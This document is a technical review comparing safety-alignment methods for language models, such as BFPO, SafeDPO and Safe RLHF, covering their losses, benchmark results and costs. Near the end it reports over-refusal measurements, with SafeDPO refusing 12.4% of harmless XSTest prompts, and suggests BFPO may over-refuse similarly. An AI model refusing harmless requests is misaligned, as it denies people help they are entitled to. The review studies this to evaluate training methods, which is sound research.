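SafeDPO belongs to BSO's family of losses. It gives each pair a weight of at most 1, which is only twice the starting weight when there is no margin. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a loss without this cap, in which $\lambda$ controls how much extra weight goes to pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. In their tests on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, $\lambda = 0.2$ worked best, and both safety and helpfulness collapsed at 0.6 and above.

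### The four types of pair

The table compares the training signals. The numbers are targets for the log-ratio of the more helpful response minus that of the less helpful one, at $\tau = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. DPO and SafeDPO have no finite target, so their columns show only which response training favors.

| More helpful / less helpful | DPO on helpfulness | DPO on safety | IPO on helpfulness | BFPO | SafeDPO |
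|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / unsafe | More helpful | More helpful | +50 | +100 | More helpful, with margin |
| Safe / safe | More helpful | Whichever raters call safer | +50 | +50 | More helpful |
| Unsafe / safe | More helpful | Less helpful | +50 | −100 | Less helpful, with margin |
| Unsafe / unsafe | More helpful | Whichever raters call safer | +50 | −50 | Pair discarded |

BFPO and SafeDPO favor the same response in every pair that contains a safe one. Kim and colleagues note that SafeDPO's recipe also works with other losses, including IPO's, though they left this to future work. With IPO's squared loss, SafeDPO's rules would set a target of $0.5/\tau$ for two safe responses and $(0.5 + \Delta)/\tau$ in favor of the safe response when only one is safe. At $\Delta = 0.5$ these targets equal BFPO's, and the two methods would differ only in how they treat pairs with two unsafe responses.

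### The dispute over pairs with two unsafe responses

When both responses are unsafe, BFPO trains the policy toward the less helpful one, because Zhang and colleagues rank a vague harmful answer above a detailed one. Kim and colleagues discard such pairs because their optimal policy gives both responses zero probability. Nguyen and colleagues argue similarly that ranking two responses with almost no probability provides no useful training signal.

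The argument for discarding pairs applies better to the end of training than to the beginning. Kim and colleagues started from a model that gave safe answers to fewer than half of their test prompts, so it was still likely to give unsafe ones. Discarding pairs may also remove the prompts on which a model most needs training, because those prompts drew two harmful answers.

Dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe is a sensible choice, but it doesn't follow from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to BSO's penalized reward. With any finite $C$, the penalty cancels between the two responses, and the more helpful one has the higher reward. Training on that reward would push the policy toward the more detailed harmful answer, the opposite of BFPO's direction. With an infinite penalty, both rewards are minus infinity and the comparison is undefined. Dropping the pair avoids both problems.

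BFPO's rule also has weaknesses. Because the target fixes only a ratio, training can reach −50 partly by making the vague harmful answer more likely. The rule also assumes that "more helpful" means more complete, even when the content is harmful. Kim and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption for the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which Zhang and colleagues also used. They report that when a user asks something like how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, the dataset often labels a reply that redirects the user as more helpful than one that gives instructions. If raters applied the same standard to two harmful replies, the "less helpful" one could be the more harmful, and BFPO would train the model toward it. However, the labels do not follow this standard consistently, since DPO on the helpfulness labels made Kim and colleagues' model less safe.

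No experiment in the three papers isolates the effect of how pairs with two unsafe responses are treated. Zhang and colleagues varied $\alpha$, but this changes all four targets at once. Setting $\alpha = 0$ also doesn't discard pairs with two unsafe responses. It sets their target to zero, which holds the policy to the reference model's ratio. In another test, they changed the targets for pairs with one unsafe response but left the target for two unsafe responses at $-0.5/\tau$. Kim and colleagues tried DPO without any pair whose more helpful response was unsafe, which removes pairs with one unsafe response along with pairs with two. They also added the margin to ordinary DPO, and Nguyen and colleagues varied $C$ and $\lambda$, but these tests don't isolate the effect either. The direct test would be to train BFPO with and without pairs of two unsafe responses and keep everything else the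 same.

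## How well does BFPO work, and what does it cost compared with Safe RLHF?

Zhang and colleagues tested BFPO on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first compared BFPO with DPO, IPO and reinforcement learning on the same model. BFPO had the best balance of safety and helpfulness, but its lead over IPO was small. They then compared the BFPO-trained model with Beaver and Llama 2, two released models trained with RLHF. Because the underlying models also differ, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

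### The main experiment

Zhang and colleagues produced the reference model by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on example conversations and safety data. They then ran BFPO on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset, and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF.

The helpfulness score comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with those of a fixed stronger model. It is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for answer length. The generative safety score is the share of harmless answers, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, averaged over four sets of prompts that try to elicit harmful text. The discriminative safety score averages results on 12 tests of how well the model recognizes bias, toxicity and moral questions.

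| Training | AlpacaEval | Generative safety | Discriminative safety | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only (Zephyr) | 10.99 | 62.94 | 59.05 | 60.99 |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91 | 56.42 | 76.66 |
| DPO, both | 14.71 | 39.71 | 58.35 | 49.03 |
| IPO, both | 13.15 | 89.76 | 58.41 | 74.09 |
| MORL, both | 10.83 | 64.88 | 58.54 | 61.71 |
| BFPO, both | 13.33 | 95.24 | 59.09 | 77.16 |

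BFPO nearly matched the generative safety of DPO trained only on safety data, and scored three times as high on AlpacaEval. DPO trained on both safety and helpfulness data scored higher than BFPO for helpfulness, but that difference could be chance. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which leaves a sampling error of about 1 point in a score near 13.

IPO achieves about 90% of BFPO's gain over DPO in generative safety, and BFPO adds another 5.5 points. BFPO's advantage over IPO is clearest on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, where the IPO model gave 59 harmful answers and the BFPO model gave 7.

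Oddly, the DPO model was trained on both helpfulness and safety data but was much less safe than Zephyr, a public model built from Mistral-7B with helpfulness data alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simply mixing the two kinds of data biases training toward the helpfulness data, but that bias would not make a model less safe than one trained without safety data.

MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning) uses PPO to maximize a weighted sum of rewards. Zhang and colleagues took the rewards for safety and helpfulness from one public model, ArmoRM, and generative safety was only 2 points above Zephyr's. They suspect that ArmoRM scored different responses too similarly for the model to learn from them. Safe RLHF trains its own cost model on responses from the model being improved, so MORL's result is weak evidence against RLHF in general.

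The discriminative safety score barely changed, from 59.05 for Zephyr to 59.09 for BFPO. This score is an average that treats higher results as better on every test, including CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model favors the more stereotyped of two sentences. On that test, results further above 50% are worse. Over the other 11 tests, BFPO averages 58.5 and Zephyr 58.8. Another test, WinoGrande, is listed under bias but mainly measures whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The generative score is more informative here because BFPO aims to change how a model responds.

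### Adding safety to a finished model

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr further without collecting new human labels. Zephyr wrote two responses to each of 9,000 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the researchers kept about 1,500 prompts that led to harmful responses. HarmBench supplied the safety labels, and the ranking model PairRM chose the more helpful response in each pair. Training took about 10 minutes on four Nvidia A100 chips.

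| Model | AlpacaEval | Generative safety |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 10.99 | 62.94 |
| Zephyr + DPO | 13.07 | 74.39 |
| Zephyr + IPO | 13.74 | 72.82 |
| Zephyr + MORL | 12.56 | 65.02 |
| Zephyr + BFPO | 14.41 | 88.79 |

(The AlpacaEval scores for IPO and MORL come from the paper's full results. Its summary table lists 13.07 for both, the same as for DPO.)

BFPO's lead over IPO is much larger here, at 16 points. One possible reason is that many of the pairs contain two harmful responses. HarmBench's yes-or-no labels do not show which of the two is safer, and the paper does not explain which one counted as the winner for DPO and IPO. If it was the more helpful response, DPO and IPO trained the model in the opposite direction to BFPO on these pairs.

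HarmBench also graded the generative test, so the models may have learned to match this classifier's judgments, including its mistakes. DPO, IPO and BFPO all had access to the same labels, so the overlap makes the size of their gains more doubtful than their ranking. A different grader would give a better estimate of both.

The experiment also raises questions about two of the baselines. IPO beat DPO by 50 points in the main experiment but did slightly worse than DPO in this one, so DPO's low score in the main experiment may reflect a problem with that run or data mix. MORL's scores on three of the four generative tests are identical to two decimal places in both experiments, even though the two MORL models had different starting points and training data, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

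### How stable the results are

Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the four-response toy problem. Each language-model result is a single score, with no estimate of how much it would vary if they trained the model again. Their tests of the shift $\alpha$ give some indication:

| $\alpha$ | AlpacaEval | Generative safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.76 | 92.87 |
| 0.1 | 13.61 | 87.39 |
| 0.3 | 14.06 | 91.73 |
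| 0.5 | 13.33 | 95.24 |
| 0.7 | 9.01 | 96.28 |
| 0.9 | 7.21 | 96.66 |

The results fit the formula when the shift $\alpha$ is 0.3 or more. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the target for a pair of safe responses from 70 to 10. Every helpfulness pair has this same target, so the model learns less from the helpfulness data and becomes safer but less helpful.

The theory does not predict the drop between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The drop is 5.48 points, the same as BFPO's lead over IPO in the main experiment, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ BFPO is less safe than IPO. Either a small shift has a real effect, or scores vary by several points from run to run, in which case BFPO's lead over IPO could be partly luck.

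Drawing each batch equally from the two datasets also affects the comparison. At $\alpha = 0$, sampling batches at random from the combined data instead lowered generative safety from 92.87 to 88.76 and raised AlpacaEval from 12.76 to 15.59. The size of the change is surprising because each dataset has 30,000 pairs, so random batches would also be balanced on average.

When both methods were trained on the plain mix, BFPO with $\alpha = 0$ was 1 point less safe than IPO and 2.4 points more helpful. Zhang and colleagues did not test IPO with equal batches, or BFPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ on the plain mix, so BFPO's lead in the main experiment could come from the batches rather than the labeling function.

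BFPO is also sensitive to the KL coefficient $\tau$. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1, which divides every target by ten, lowered generative safety to 81.45 and the AlpacaEval score to 6.40. Values of 0.5 and 1 gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues note that a different $\tau$ also needs a different learning rate and training length. They used 0.01 for all the baselines, so IPO may not have had its best setting either.

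The target for pairs with exactly one safe response mattered less for safety. Generative safety stayed between 94.25 and 95.47 with targets of 75, 100, 150 and 250, while the AlpacaEval score fell from about 13 at 75 and 100 to 11.36 at 150 and 9.00 at 250. IPO's target for these pairs is 50, half of BFPO's. This difference probably explains little of BFPO's lead, although no run used a target of 50.

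Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the model's own layers. BFPO's lead over IPO in generative safety shrank to less than 1 point (94.73 versus 93.97). Its discriminative score was 6 points higher than IPO's, mostly because it did better on justice, simple ethical questions and toxicity. Helpfulness fell to 7.77 for BFPO and 6.14 for IPO. The researchers say they had too little time to tune the settings.

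None of these experiments measures over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests that look dangerous. A model that refused most requests would score poorly on AlpacaEval, but few of the benchmark's instructions look dangerous.

### How Safe RLHF works

Safe RLHF uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Josef Dai and colleagues trained the reward model on helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. They trained the cost model $C$ on harmlessness comparisons and on safety labels together:

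$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

$y_w$ is the more harmful response, $y_l$ the less harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two push the cost above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. Unlike BFPO's safety label, the cost also reflects how harmful a response is.

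The policy maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, turns this limit into a penalty on harm:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big(R(y)\big) + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big(C(y)\big) - \text{limit}\Big)$$

PPO updates the policy to increase $R - \lambda C$, again with a KL penalty. If the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more in the next update; if it is below, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

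BFPO has no such adjustment, since $\alpha$ stays the same throughout training. Dai and colleagues tested whether adjusting the penalty matters by trying seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate values produced smaller improvements than the adjustable penalty.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later attempts to tighten Safe RLHF's constraint. One of them, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on average harmfulness with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

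Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA model. In each round, the current model wrote three to six responses per prompt, crowdworkers compared and labeled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models. The researchers also red-teamed the model before the second and third rounds.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of those from the final model, Beaver-v3. Human raters also found Beaver-v3 more helpful by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

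### The comparison with Beaver and Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues tested Beaver-v3 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 themselves. The data sizes below are those they list for the preference-training stage.

| Model | Data | AlpacaEval | Generative safety | Discriminative safety | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v3 | 300K | 1.00 | 91.23 | 52.38 | 71.80 |
| Llama 2 | 1M | 7.60 | 96.21 | 51.38 | 73.80 |
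| BFPO | 30K | 13.33 | 95.24 | 59.09 | 77.16 |

Much of BFPO's advantage probably comes from its base model, Mistral-7B, which is newer and stronger than the models behind Beaver and Llama 2. Zephyr, which has the same base and no safety training, beat both Beaver and Llama 2 on AlpacaEval and discriminative safety. BFPO's lead over Llama 2 in average safety comes entirely from the discriminative score, which BFPO training barely changed. In generative safety, BFPO is 1 point behind Llama 2 but 4 points ahead of Beaver.

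Beaver's low AlpacaEval score (1.00) doesn't contradict its success among human raters, because the two tests measure different things. AlpacaEval compares models with a strong competitor on general instructions. For the human evaluation, Dai and colleagues compared Beaver with its own starting model and used many prompts about safety.

The paper's full results also include Meta's Llama 3, which beats BFPO on both AlpacaEval (22.90) and average safety (77.74). Zhang and colleagues leave it out of this comparison. Including it would not have made the comparison fairer, since Llama 3 also has a different base model, but BFPO would no longer have come first.

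### Computation and human labor

Zhang and colleagues list 30K pairs of data for BFPO, but elsewhere in the paper they describe using 30,000 helpfulness pairs plus 30,000 safety pairs. By that count, BFPO used 20% as much data as Beaver rather than 10%.

Producing the reference model took about six hours on four A100 chips, and BFPO took another six, about 48 GPU-hours in total. Zhang and colleagues give no GPU-hours for Beaver or Llama 2, so their claim to have used less than 10% of the computation is unsupported. *Safe RLHF* describes its financial costs as substantial.

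A large saving is still plausible, because BFPO runs only two models, the policy and the reference model, on existing responses. Safe RLHF also runs a reward model and a cost model of the same size, generates new responses throughout training, and repeats the process three times. These differences alone do not show whether the saving reaches 90%.

How much human labor BFPO saves depends on whether the Safe RLHF team's annotation work is counted, since BFPO's safety data came from it. For that work, Dai and colleagues selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates. The annotators earned an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. Researchers checked at least 10% of every batch and required 90% agreement before accepting it.

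BFPO reuses this work without adding to it, which is an advantage for a developer with a new model and no annotation budget. But Safe RLHF's reward and cost models are also public, and a developer could reuse them with PPO. Comparing BFPO with that setup would have been a closer test against Safe RLHF than comparing it with MORL using ArmoRM.

### Comparisons from a shared starting model

Kim and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with SafeDPO, the supervised method that favors the same response as BFPO whenever a pair contains at least one safe response. They started both methods from the same model, Alpaca-7B fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF. Five annotators then rated two responses from each trained model to 100 test questions.

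| Model | Safety (human rating) | Helpfulness (human rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

With 200 responses per model, the differences between Safe RLHF and SafeDPO are too small to matter. Supervised training on safety labels can therefore match Safe RLHF under these conditions, which makes the similar claim for BFPO more believable. Annotators also found that both methods made the starting model much less helpful, although automatic judges had rated it more helpful after training. Kim and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the dataset's helpfulness labels, which follow different criteria from the annotators'.

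They also tested over-refusal with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 harmful prompts. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. It gave harmless answers to all the harmful prompts, while Safe RLHF did so for 84.5% of them. DPO trained only on harmlessness labels came close to Safe RLHF, refusing 4% of the harmless prompts and answering 81.5% of the harmful ones harmlessly. BFPO might over-refuse as SafeDPO does, because their training signals are similar.

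Not every supervised method matches Safe RLHF on safety. In *MidPO*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on Alpaca-7B by how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's, averaged over three sets of prompts and two kinds of automatic judge. Safe RLHF won 79% of comparisons on safety and 51% on helpfulness, while MODPO, a supervised method, won 63% and 52%.

Qi and colleagues' own method, MidPO, won 86% and 63%. It trains separate components for safety and helpfulness, plus a router that sets how much weight each gets for a given prompt. The Safe RLHF team's reward and cost models served as one kind of judge, but Qi and colleagues had also used them to train MidPO, so those scores may overstate its performance. MidPO also led on both averages when GPT-4o was the judge.

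Qi and colleagues cite BFPO but leave it out of their main comparison, and so do Kim and colleagues. Neither set of results shows how BFPO would rank against Safe RLHF on the same base model.
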